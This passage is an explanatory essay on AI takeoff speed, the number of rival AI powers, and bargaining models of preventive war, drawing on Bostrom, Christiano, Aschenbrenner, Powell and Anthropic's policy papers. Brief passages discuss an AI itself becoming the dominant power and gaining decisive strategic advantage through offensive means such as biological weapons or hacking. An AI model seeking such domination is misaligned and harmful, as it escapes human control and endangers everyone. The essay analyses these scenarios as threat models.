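# How AI takeoff speed affects the number of rival AI powers and their reasons to fight

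## What takeoff speed means, and why shifts in power can lead to war

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts in calendar time, regardless of when it starts. A takeoff could begin decades from now and finish within a week, or begin soon and last thirty years.

People who study war are interested in takeoff speed because of a two-step argument. First, speed determines how many AI powers there will be. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, the government or company that starts first may finish before anyone else has begun. The world is then unipolar, with one dominant power. If takeoff lasts twenty years, rivals have time to copy, buy or steal what the leader has, and the world stays multipolar, with several powers of comparable strength. Second, the number of powers and the pace at which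 their relative strength changes determine whether they race to arm, strike first or settle. Writers who accept both steps can still disagree about which speed is more dangerous, because states have reasons to fight in both kinds of world, though the reasons differ.

The first step comes from writing about AI, and the second rests on a theory of war that political scientists developed in the 1990s and 2000s for states with ordinary armies.

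### Measuring a takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), named for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field. He sorted takeoffs by duration, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* lists as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. For questions about rival governments, it is more useful to split takeoffs in the middle of his moderate category, because a state can do things in six years, such as build up an army or negotiate a treaty, that it can't do in six months. Here, a fast takeoff takes from days to about a year, and a slow takeoff takes several years or decades, with large economic effects along the way.

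Bostrom also offered a simple equation for what sets the speed:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given effort. Effort grows slowly while humans do the research, but once AI does most of it, effort grows along with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and this feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about how recalcitrance changes near and above human-level intelligence.

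Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different measure in his blog post *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), one that statisticians could in principle calculate from national accounts. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He argues that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already be speeding up the economy, probably for years. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. At 3 percent growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never come near.

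Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for a case that failed this kind of test, where output doubled within some span without first doubling over a span four times as long. The period after 1300 came close, as output doubled in 300 years after 1,200 years without a doubling. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen, so he didn't count this as a true instance.

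Economic output is a doubtful measure of takeoff speed for military questions. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using it as a proxy at all, because the point of no return could come well before or well after growth accelerates. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* adds that while the AI-driven part of the economy is small, even rapid growth in it barely changes the total. The technology could therefore develop gradually for years before suddenly showing up in the output figures, and a government watching only those figures would think the takeoff had been fast.

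### Speed, discontinuity and lead

People discussing takeoff often conflate three quantities that can vary separately. Speed is how long takeoff lasts. A discontinuity is a jump in ability well above the earlier trend. A lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's current ability.

A takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity, for example if it takes thirty weeks and each week's system is only somewhat better than the last. Progress can also change pace partway. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually until it has nearly human general intelligence, then very rapidly once it crosses some threshold. The page recommends separating the shape of progress before takeoff from the speed of takeoff itself, and suggests that some of the best-known participants in the debate have talked past each other by confusing the two. It also quotes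 Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, who finds it extremely implausible that humanity would reach high-level AI without first having AI that a skilled and well-funded group could use to gain a decisive strategic advantage. On his view, a fast takeoff would probably start when a slow one was already well under way. If he is right, AI would already be one of governments' main worries when even a fast takeoff began.

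The number of powers depends on how long the lead is relative to the takeoff, so a fast takeoff gives a single winner only if the leads going into it are long enough. If two projects are six months apart and the takeoff lasts ten years, the follower is 95% of the way through when the leader finishes. If the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower starts. But if the lead is only one week, the follower is close behind at the end even in a three-month takeoff.

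A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). It requires much more than being the strongest country in the world, which the United States has been for decades without being able to dictate to everyone else.

Sotala argues that a fast takeoff is sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage but not necessary. He is writing about an AI acting for itself, but the reasoning also applies to a state. To dominate, an attacker needs an offensive ability that beats the corresponding defence. One such ability, such as biological warfare, could be enough even if the AI's other skills are moderate. The attacker also needs to be able to rebuild and run things afterwards, and weapons that spread indiscriminately are a poor choice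 if the attacker is vulnerable to them too. Both constraints apply strongly to a human government. However, Issawiki's reconstruction of Christiano's position suggests that followers with almost equally capable AI could fight back fairly well, and would soon reach the level of capability that had made the leader so threatening. In that case, a large technical lead might never turn into domination.

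*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* lists three ways superintelligence might give a state a decisive strategic advantage: outgrowing the rest of the world economically, inventing and deploying new wonder weapons, or undermining rivals' second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Its author thinks a country that alone had superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage. No calculation supports this judgement, but a rival government could fear that outcome without being certain of it.

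### Why war is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) showed that fear of a rival's future strength isn't enough to explain a war. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement it ends in. To explain a war, we also need to know why they didn't reach that agreement.

His example has two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The expected value of fighting is therefore half of $100, less $20, or $30. Both players do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if the prize has a value of 1, state A wins with probability p, and war costs the two states cA and cB, then both prefer any division that gives A a share between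 p − cA and p + cB. The width of this bargaining range is the combined cost of war. A shift in power moves the range but doesn't close it. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires showing what keeps them from settling within the range.

Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each gains from exaggerating. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Talking may not help. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew better than Russia how good the Japanese army had become, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about it, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. AI seems likely to make this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points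 out that satellites can show roughly how much computing capacity a rival has, but the rival's algorithms are far harder to judge from outside.

The second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it. Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but no one enforces agreements between great powers.

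Fearon also allows that some prizes can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne over which France and Prussia quarrelled in 1870, but he doubts that this explains many wars, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation. Two states could award an indivisible prize by lottery, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser of the draw could refuse to honour it, which is again a commitment problem.

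Powell thinks the field had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In the standard models based on it, better information leads to peace, because a state that knows what its opponent would accept always prefers to offer it. But Britain in the 1930s became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him. The same could happen between AI powers. Inspections that made each side's AI programme fully visible would remove private information as a cause of war, but might leave the worse cause in place.

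### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Arguments about AI often involve preventive and pre-emptive attacks, and writers often swap the two terms. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Levy, a scholar of the causes of war, writes that pre-emptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want a war in the short term to avoid one on worse terms later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses "pre-emptive" for a war to keep an adversary from reaching superintelligence, but under these stricter definitions that war would be preventive, since the adversary isn't about to attack.

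Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a fair gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to turn away. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate later. In the $100 game, suppose that whoever attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth $55 to each player, so a settlement that kept both from attacking would have to pay out $110, more than the $100 available. Fearon doubts that many real first-strike advantages are this extreme. He thinks they more often narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other causes more likely to lead to war. Whether AI powers in a crisis would have reason to strike first depends partly on how much time their leaders have.

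Preventive motives look more common in the historical record. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The motives can also mix. Levy follows a reading in which German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame.

Powell showed that the two kinds of attack share a mechanism. When striking first is an advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its rival. The waiting state's relative power drops, over hours instead of years, and it has to decide whether any deal on offer makes up for the drop.

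### How a fall in power produces war

In Powell's general argument, two states repeatedly divide a flow of benefits, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can fight at any time to lock in an expected share, but fighting destroys part of the total. Suppose one state is weak today and will be strong tomorrow. To avoid an attack, it must offer its rival enough through a mix of today's benefits and promises of future ones. The rival will believe only limited promises, because once the rising state is strong, it won't accept less than it could win by fighting. If today's benefits and the believable promises are together worth less than the declining state could win by fighting now, the declining state fights. In Powell's terms, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power over one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received what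 it could secure by force.

Foreseeing the problem doesn't help the two states avoid it. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

A small model makes this exact. The prize is worth 1 each year, forever. Each state values next year's share at d times this year's, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d). Let p be the declining side's chance of winning a war now, D how much that chance will fall by next year, and c the cost of war to the declining side as a share of the whole stream. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize permanently. As in Fearon's model, the rising side proposes terms each year, and the declining side accepts them or fights.

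If the declining side attacks now, it can expect

(p − c)/(1 − d).

If it waits, its chance of winning drops to p − D, and from then on the rising side need offer no more than the declining side could get by fighting at those odds, which is (p − D − c)/(1 − d). The most the rising side can do to soften this is to hand over the entire prize this year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(p − D − c)/(1 − d).

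The declining side attacks when the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and collecting terms gives the condition for war:

dD > (1 − d)(1 − p + c).

The left-hand term is next year's loss of power, discounted. The right-hand term is the most that the rising side can concede this year beyond what fighting is worth, scaled down because one year is only a small part of the stream.

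In this example, p = 0.7, c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, so the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The table compares a sudden loss of 40 percentage points with the same loss spread over ten yearly steps. The unit in its first two rows is one year's worth of the prize, and the whole stream is worth ten of these units.

| | 40 points in one year | 4 points a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Value of attacking now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
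| Most it can get by waiting | 1.9 | 5.14 |
| dD, against a threshold of 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| Result in the first year | war | peace |

In the sudden case, if the rising side also loses 0.2 by fighting, war leaves the declining side with 5 and the rising side with 1, and destroys the other 4. A permanent 70–30 split would give them 7 and 3. But a year later the rising side would have the 70 percent chance of winning, so war would be worth 5 to it, and its promise to accept 3 would be hard to keep. To give the declining side as much as it would get by attacking, the rising side would have to hand over 4.1 years' worth of the prize up front, but it has only one year's worth to give.

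In the gradual case, the rising side can compensate the declining side each year, giving it 86 percent of the prize in the first year, 82 percent in the second, and so on down to 50 percent in the tenth. After that the declining side gets 10 percent a year, as it would have after a sudden fall, but in no year would it have done better by fighting than by waiting. The threshold also rises during the decline, from 0.05 in the first year to 0.086 in the tenth, so if power shifts by the same amount each year, the first year is the most dangerous.

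### How far the result can be trusted

The difference between the two columns is the main theoretical reason to think a fast takeoff is more likely to start a war. But that difference depends on the numbers, and some small changes to them reverse it.

The result depends partly on how patient governments are. If d rises from 0.9 to 0.95, meaning that governments care a little more about the future, the threshold falls to 0.025. The gradual decline now scores 0.038, so the declining side attacks in the slow case too. With the other numbers unchanged, the switch comes at a d of about 0.93. Far-sighted governments are more willing to attack in this model because they have more to lose from years of weakness. The political scientist Krainin (2015) uses a more general argument to reach a compatible conclusion, that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war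 may come only after some delay. A slow takeoff can therefore lead to war even if each year's change is small.

Whether a shift in power leads to war also depends on who has the bargaining power. In Powell's own model of preventive war, the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. With the numbers above, waiting would then be worth 5.5 to the declining side and attacking 5, so even the sudden fall would not lead to war. But a state that is about to be outclassed is unlikely to dictate terms in this way.

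 The gap between the two versions shows how much turns on who can set the terms once power has shifted.

The cost of war matters most when it is very high. The formula holds only if the declining side would still be willing to fight after its power falls, which requires p − D to be larger than c. Otherwise, it can expect nothing in later years, so it compares a war now with one good year. In the sudden case, it stops attacking once a war would cost it more than 60 percent of the whole stream, which a nuclear war could easily do.

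The derivation also assumes that both sides know all the numbers, that striking first brings no advantage, and that the prize can be divided in any proportion. The first two assumptions would be hard to satisfy in a real takeoff. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, which applies Fearon's framework to nuclear-armed states, distinguishes fundamental instability from failures to navigate. In fundamental instability, no peaceful arrangement is in everyone's interest to maintain. In a failure to navigate, such an arrangement exists, but leaders miss it because they misread the situation or run out of time. The model above covers only fundamental instability. Rapid change would also make failures to navigate more likely, since leaders would be guessing at D while it was changing.

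D is easy to misjudge because it measures the chance of winning a war. Even an enormous improvement in a laboratory AI system changes D only when someone has built usable military force with it, or a rival government believes someone soon will.

The model assumes that the two states have no control over the shift in power. In practice, they can bargain over its sources. Powell gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples of concessions that make the other side stronger. Drawing on later work by Fearon, he reports that such bargaining can stay peaceful as long as small concessions shift power by small amounts. It can break down when one concession causes a large shift, as giving up a key mountain pass might. Selling advanced chips would also strengthen the other side, and whether selling some of them would shift power a little or a lot depends on whether AI progress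 has thresholds.

Powell adds that war can start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer fighting one war to paying that cost indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the expense of staying permanently ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict on the United States. He apparently believed that deterrence would work, but he worried that paying for it indefinitely would drive the country to either war or some form of dictatorship, and that the government might then have to consider starting the war at the time that suited it best.

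## The view that a fast takeoff leaves one dominant power

In the model of war above, one state's chance of winning fell by 40 percentage points in a year. Writers who expect a fast takeoff to leave one dominant power explain how strength could shift that quickly. Rival AI projects are usually only months apart. Once AI does the research, each month brings far more progress, so the first project to start the feedback loop turns a small head start into a large lead in ability. It then uses that lead to get weapons, cyber power and wealth before anyone catches up.

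Bostrom set out the first half of this argument in *Superintelligence*. In the past technology races he looked at, the runner-up usually followed within months or a few years. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. A takeoff of days or weeks would be shorter than most of these gaps, so he thought it would probably have a single winner.

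Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defended a more extreme version in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He thought a single project's AI might improve its own design and outgrow the rest of the world, possibly within weeks. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms that bought and copied each other's tools, which would keep any one of them from getting far ahead.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the dominant power might well be the AI itself. The argument applies to relations between states only if a government or company keeps control of the AI it builds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this version the dominance doctrine and distinguishes it from predictions of human extinction by its assumption that humans keep control.

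### Why research might run ten times faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quantified the feedback loop in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He notes that AI can start the loop by automating only AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers and engineers at the time, but he estimated that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that these would soon work at more than ten times human speed.

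Each year at that time, better algorithms roughly tripled what a given amount of computing could achieve. Ten years at that rate is a 100,000-fold gain, which Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could probably achieve in a year or less. He compared a gain of that size to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models that he likened to a preschooler and a smart high schooler.

He estimates only a tenfold speed-up from what he describes as a millionfold increase in research effort, because the automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than the humans had. He thinks they could still get ten times as much out of those chips by testing ideas on small models, catching bugs before a run starts and predicting which experiments are worth running. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would save a factor of three to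 ten on most projects.

### What a six-month lead becomes

Progress can be measured in ordinary years, where one ordinary year is the amount of progress human researchers make in a year. If a leader is six months ahead and both sides advance at the ordinary rate, the follower stays half an ordinary year behind. But if the leader's AI takes over the research and makes it ten times faster, the leader makes five ordinary years of progress in the next six months. By then the follower has only reached the point at which the leader's speed-up began, so it is five ordinary years behind.

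What happens after that depends on what the follower can do. The table shows how many ordinary years the follower is behind the leader, six and twelve months after the leader speeds up.

| | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| The follower also runs ten times faster once it reaches the same ability | 5.0 | 5.0 |
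| The follower runs three times faster from the start, then ten times faster once it reaches the same ability | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The follower steals the leader's model after three months and matches its speed | 0 | 0 |
| The follower steals the model after three months but has fewer chips | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The last row uses an estimate from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack suggests that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times faster when the two labs' AI is equally good.

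In the third row, the follower goes through the same speed-up six months after the leader, so it is always six months behind. The difference in ability grows from half a year of progress at the ordinary rate to five years. If the leader drops back to the ordinary rate after a year, the follower reaches the same point six months later, and the difference shrinks to half a year again. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, holds that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow. In this arithmetic, the gap keeps growing only if the follower can't run as fast as the leader or if the speed-up itself accelerates. Otherwise the leader is far stronger for about a year, and to dominate permanently it has to use that time to stop the follower from catching up.

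The figures also assume that every source of AI progress speeds up equally. Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of progress to algorithms, and much of the rest comes from building more computing capacity, which requires factories and power stations. If algorithms account for exactly half and only they speed up, total progress runs 5.5 times faster, and after six months the follower is behind by 2.75 years of ordinary progress instead of five years.

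### What the margin could buy

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI progress could produce much faster military progress through weapons research. Billions of automated scientists would work on military technology and compress a century of advances into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

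Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers will bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of military technology, about the same as the coalition's lead over Iraq. But a lead of six months would equal only five years, and armies with equipment five years out of date don't usually collapse in 100 hours, as Iraq's did.

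Wealth takes even longer to matter. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. An economy growing 30 percent a year is only 14 percent larger after six months. After ten years, it would be about ten times as large as one that started at the same size and grew 3 percent a year. A leader could therefore become dominant through wealth over a decade, but a follower six months behind would have started its own boom long before then.

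For a lead of months, Aschenbrenner relies on a different claim, that the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves to make one power dominant, before anyone deploys them widely. He suggests that they could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking, direct small drone swarms to threaten its leaders, or design biological weapons. This is the weakest step in the argument, because he presents it as plausible without estimating how likely any of these attacks would be to work. The drones and biological weapons would also still have to be made in a factory or laboratory, however quickly an AI designed them.

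In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt, as Christiano does, that a leader could dominate a rival only slightly behind it. They imagine numbered levels of AI capability and suggest that dominance might require a gap as wide as the one between level 15 and level 30. If so, it matters little who reaches superintelligence first unless the follower is many levels behind at that moment. Aschenbrenner could accept this, since he expects the speed-up to open a gap of that size. But the follower would have to be unable to speed up its own progress or steal the leader's technology for long enough for the gap to open.

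He argues that the United States should have a lead of about two years instead of two months, so that it could slow down for safety during the intelligence explosion without losing its lead. Under his proposal, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

### How Anthropic has used the argument

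Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made versions of this argument to investors and governments. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. He hoped they could make that advantage last, and perhaps achieve an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the upper hand democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

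Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028 and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. The paper argues that an advantage in chips can make a lead grow, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and build better AI, which then helps with the next round of research. It cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

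This is a milder claim than Aschenbrenner's. Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line, and a lead could grow through chips, customers and allies without an intelligence explosion. The paper also estimates that American models were only several months ahead when it was published, despite America's enormous advantage in chips. It attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, data centres outside China and distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Closing these loopholes could lengthen the lead if that explanation is right, but a lead of 12 to 24 months is much less likely if Chinese labs have stayed close mainly through their own work. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic also competes with the labs it wants the government to restrict.

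By September, Amodei was more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He called for companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, but said that democracies acting alone could slow only by as much as American companies led Chinese projects. If Chinese projects pulled ahead, he warned, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion. He still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. An effective speed limit would remove the main reason to expect a lead of months to become decisive, but only if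 China kept to a limit too, because otherwise China could start the loop alone.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts that better models lead to military domination without demonstrating it. A country can lead in benchmark scores and trail in robotics, manufacturing or cyber defence. The United States might have the best model in September and China in October. To build AI-driven drones, a country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units, and the owner of the best model may not have the most of these. Bauschard wants anyone who claims a decisive lead to say which capability the lead is in, whether the other side could counter it, and how long it would last.

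These questions are hard to answer if the leader is a few months ahead and AI is progressing at its ordinary rate. If the lead comes during an intelligence explosion, a believer in dominance would answer that superintelligence could design the factories as well as the drones. Bauschard also replies that if AI became powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume that the United States still controlled it.

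### Theft and rediscovery

Aschenbrenner himself stresses the risk of theft. A finished AI model is a large file, and in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* he argues that trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted if a rival could copy it. A rival that stole an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might even overtake the original leader if it took fewer precautions.

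Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report a general belief that AI companies are at level two or three, and they don't expect quick fixes to get a company to level four or five within a few months. A company that put off improving its security until its research sped up could therefore lose a six-month lead before finishing the improvements.

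The algorithms are harder still to protect. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that a company can keep its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in one secure place, but its algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' heads. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could pass on the key ideas in an hour-long call. A thief would still need the engineering skill to train large models, but he believes Chinese labs have it.

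Theft doesn't always make two powers equal, because the thief can't copy the leader's chips. In the last row of the table, the follower steals everything the leader has after three months, but nine months later it is 3.6 ordinary years behind because its research runs more slowly. It would have to keep stealing to stay level. Parrack therefore puts more weight on America's advantage in computing power, which he estimates at about nine to one overall, than on its lead of a few months in research. He also warns that without better security, a rival could erase much or all of the research lead overnight. A theft could then leave two powers with equally good AI, but with one power able to run nine times as many copies.

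A follower may be able to catch up without stealing anything. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google looked far behind, but Aschenbrenner notes that a year and a half later it was competing seriously. The ideas can be very simple. One of the major advances of the 2010s was adding a layer's input back to its output. Rivals can find such ideas independently, or guess them once they know that something has worked. In an intelligence explosion, though, the leader would find five ordinary years' worth of ideas in six months and would have strong reason to keep them secret. Human researchers at a rival lab would be unlikely to rediscover them in time, but the rival's automated researchers might, which is another reason the follower's speed matters so much in the table.

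### Diminishing returns to research

Diminishing returns could prevent the speed-up or cut it short. Aschenbrenner says that perhaps the most compelling objection he has heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who points out that tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research. If more research effort sped up progress so dramatically, Bradbury argues, they should be contributing more to what leading labs achieve. One possible answer is that most academics have few chips to experiment with, but this supports the view that chips limit progress more than the number of researchers does.

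Published estimates also suggest that adding chips speeds up research more than adding researchers does. Suppose the speed of research rises as a fixed power of the effort put into it. The estimate that a millionfold increase in effort produces a tenfold speed-up then implies a power of one-sixth, so ten times as many researchers would make progress only about 1.5 times faster. Parrack's figures for computing power imply a power of about one-half, so ten times as many chips would make research more than three times faster. Neither power has been measured, but if both are roughly right, a follower with many stolen or copied AI researchers and few chips would gain much less than one would expect from the number of researchers.

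Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Aschenbrenner accepts this, but calls it a "knife-edge assumption" that a millionfold increase in effort would be exactly enough to hold progress steady. This is a good argument against expecting no speed-up at all, but a weaker guide to how long a speed-up would last. He thinks the evidence favours continued acceleration, and that the initial boost would in any case carry progress a long way before returns diminished too far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the question as open.

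How long AI progress keeps accelerating determines what happens to the lead. Suppose the leader's AI first doubles in ability in three months, and a follower goes through the same stages six months later. If every doubling takes three months, the leader is always four times as capable as the follower. If each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the leader is about five times as capable when the follower starts and 30 times as capable six months later. If each doubling takes 25 percent longer, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.4 over the same six months.

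Diminishing returns can also help the follower directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that when each further advance requires more data and computing power, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up, especially if the follower can distil the leader's models. The leader would then be furthest ahead near the start of the takeoff, when it would have had the least time to build weapons.

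## The view that a slow takeoff leaves several near-equal powers

Paul Christiano and Robin Hanson expect many firms to improve AI in many small steps, with each firm's rivals buying, copying or stealing most of what it learns. Research would then speed up everywhere at about the same time, so they doubt that one project's research could run ten times faster while everyone else's carried on as before. A leader would face rivals with AI almost as good as its own, who could join forces if it threatened them.

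### Why progress might be continuous

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson says the sudden, local explosion that Yudkowsky expected would require a small team with tiny resources to find one improvement to its AI's architecture big enough to outdo everyone else's combined effort. He thinks this is unlikely because innovation is rarely so "lumpy", as he puts it in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says most innovation consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones. If he is right, a project gains little by keeping one improvement secret, and would have to keep hundreds secret to get far ahead.

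Yudkowsky's counterexample, which Hanson quotes in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers threw out everything humans had learned about the game, and the program quickly became better than its predecessors without redesigning itself. This is good evidence that one method can produce a large jump at one task, but weaker evidence for such jumps across the wide range of abilities a state would need to defeat another.

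Hanson also argues from economic history that the world economy has doubled at a steady rate for long periods because each innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that he never explains why the trend should continue. To predict what a nuclear bomb would do to New York, one would reason from what is known about explosions and cities, and past growth rates would be little help.

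Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before its most powerful versions arrive because a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an effect on the world. He thinks history mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. That exception makes the pattern a less reliable guide to military power, although even a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons didn't let the United States dominate the Soviet Union.

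Christiano thinks the best argument against his view is that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees despite being closely related. If early AI systems were like chimpanzees, they would be of little use until a small improvement made them enormously powerful. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers will be trying to make each version useful.

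*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, but he was never certain that takeoff would be gradual. When he proposed his test based on the doubling of world output, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent. In a later reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised this to 40 to 50 percent, with almost all of that probability in cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10 percent to the abrupt takeoff that Yudkowsky's side has in mind.

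Continuous progress can also be quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Davidson's model has no sudden jump, but its last stage would count as a fast takeoff when measured in calendar time.

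Smooth progress also doesn't guarantee several powers. If a leader's AI improves smoothly but 5 percent a month faster than its rival's, it will be about 19 times as capable as its rival's after five years. The rival stays close only if it can obtain the leader's discoveries.

### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) writes that Christiano has said the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who agree with Christiano expect technology to spread as it did then, through trade and theft, and expect coalitions to hold back whoever gets ahead.

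The history of industrialisation supports the claim about theft. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officers. Several countries industrialised and kept each other in check.

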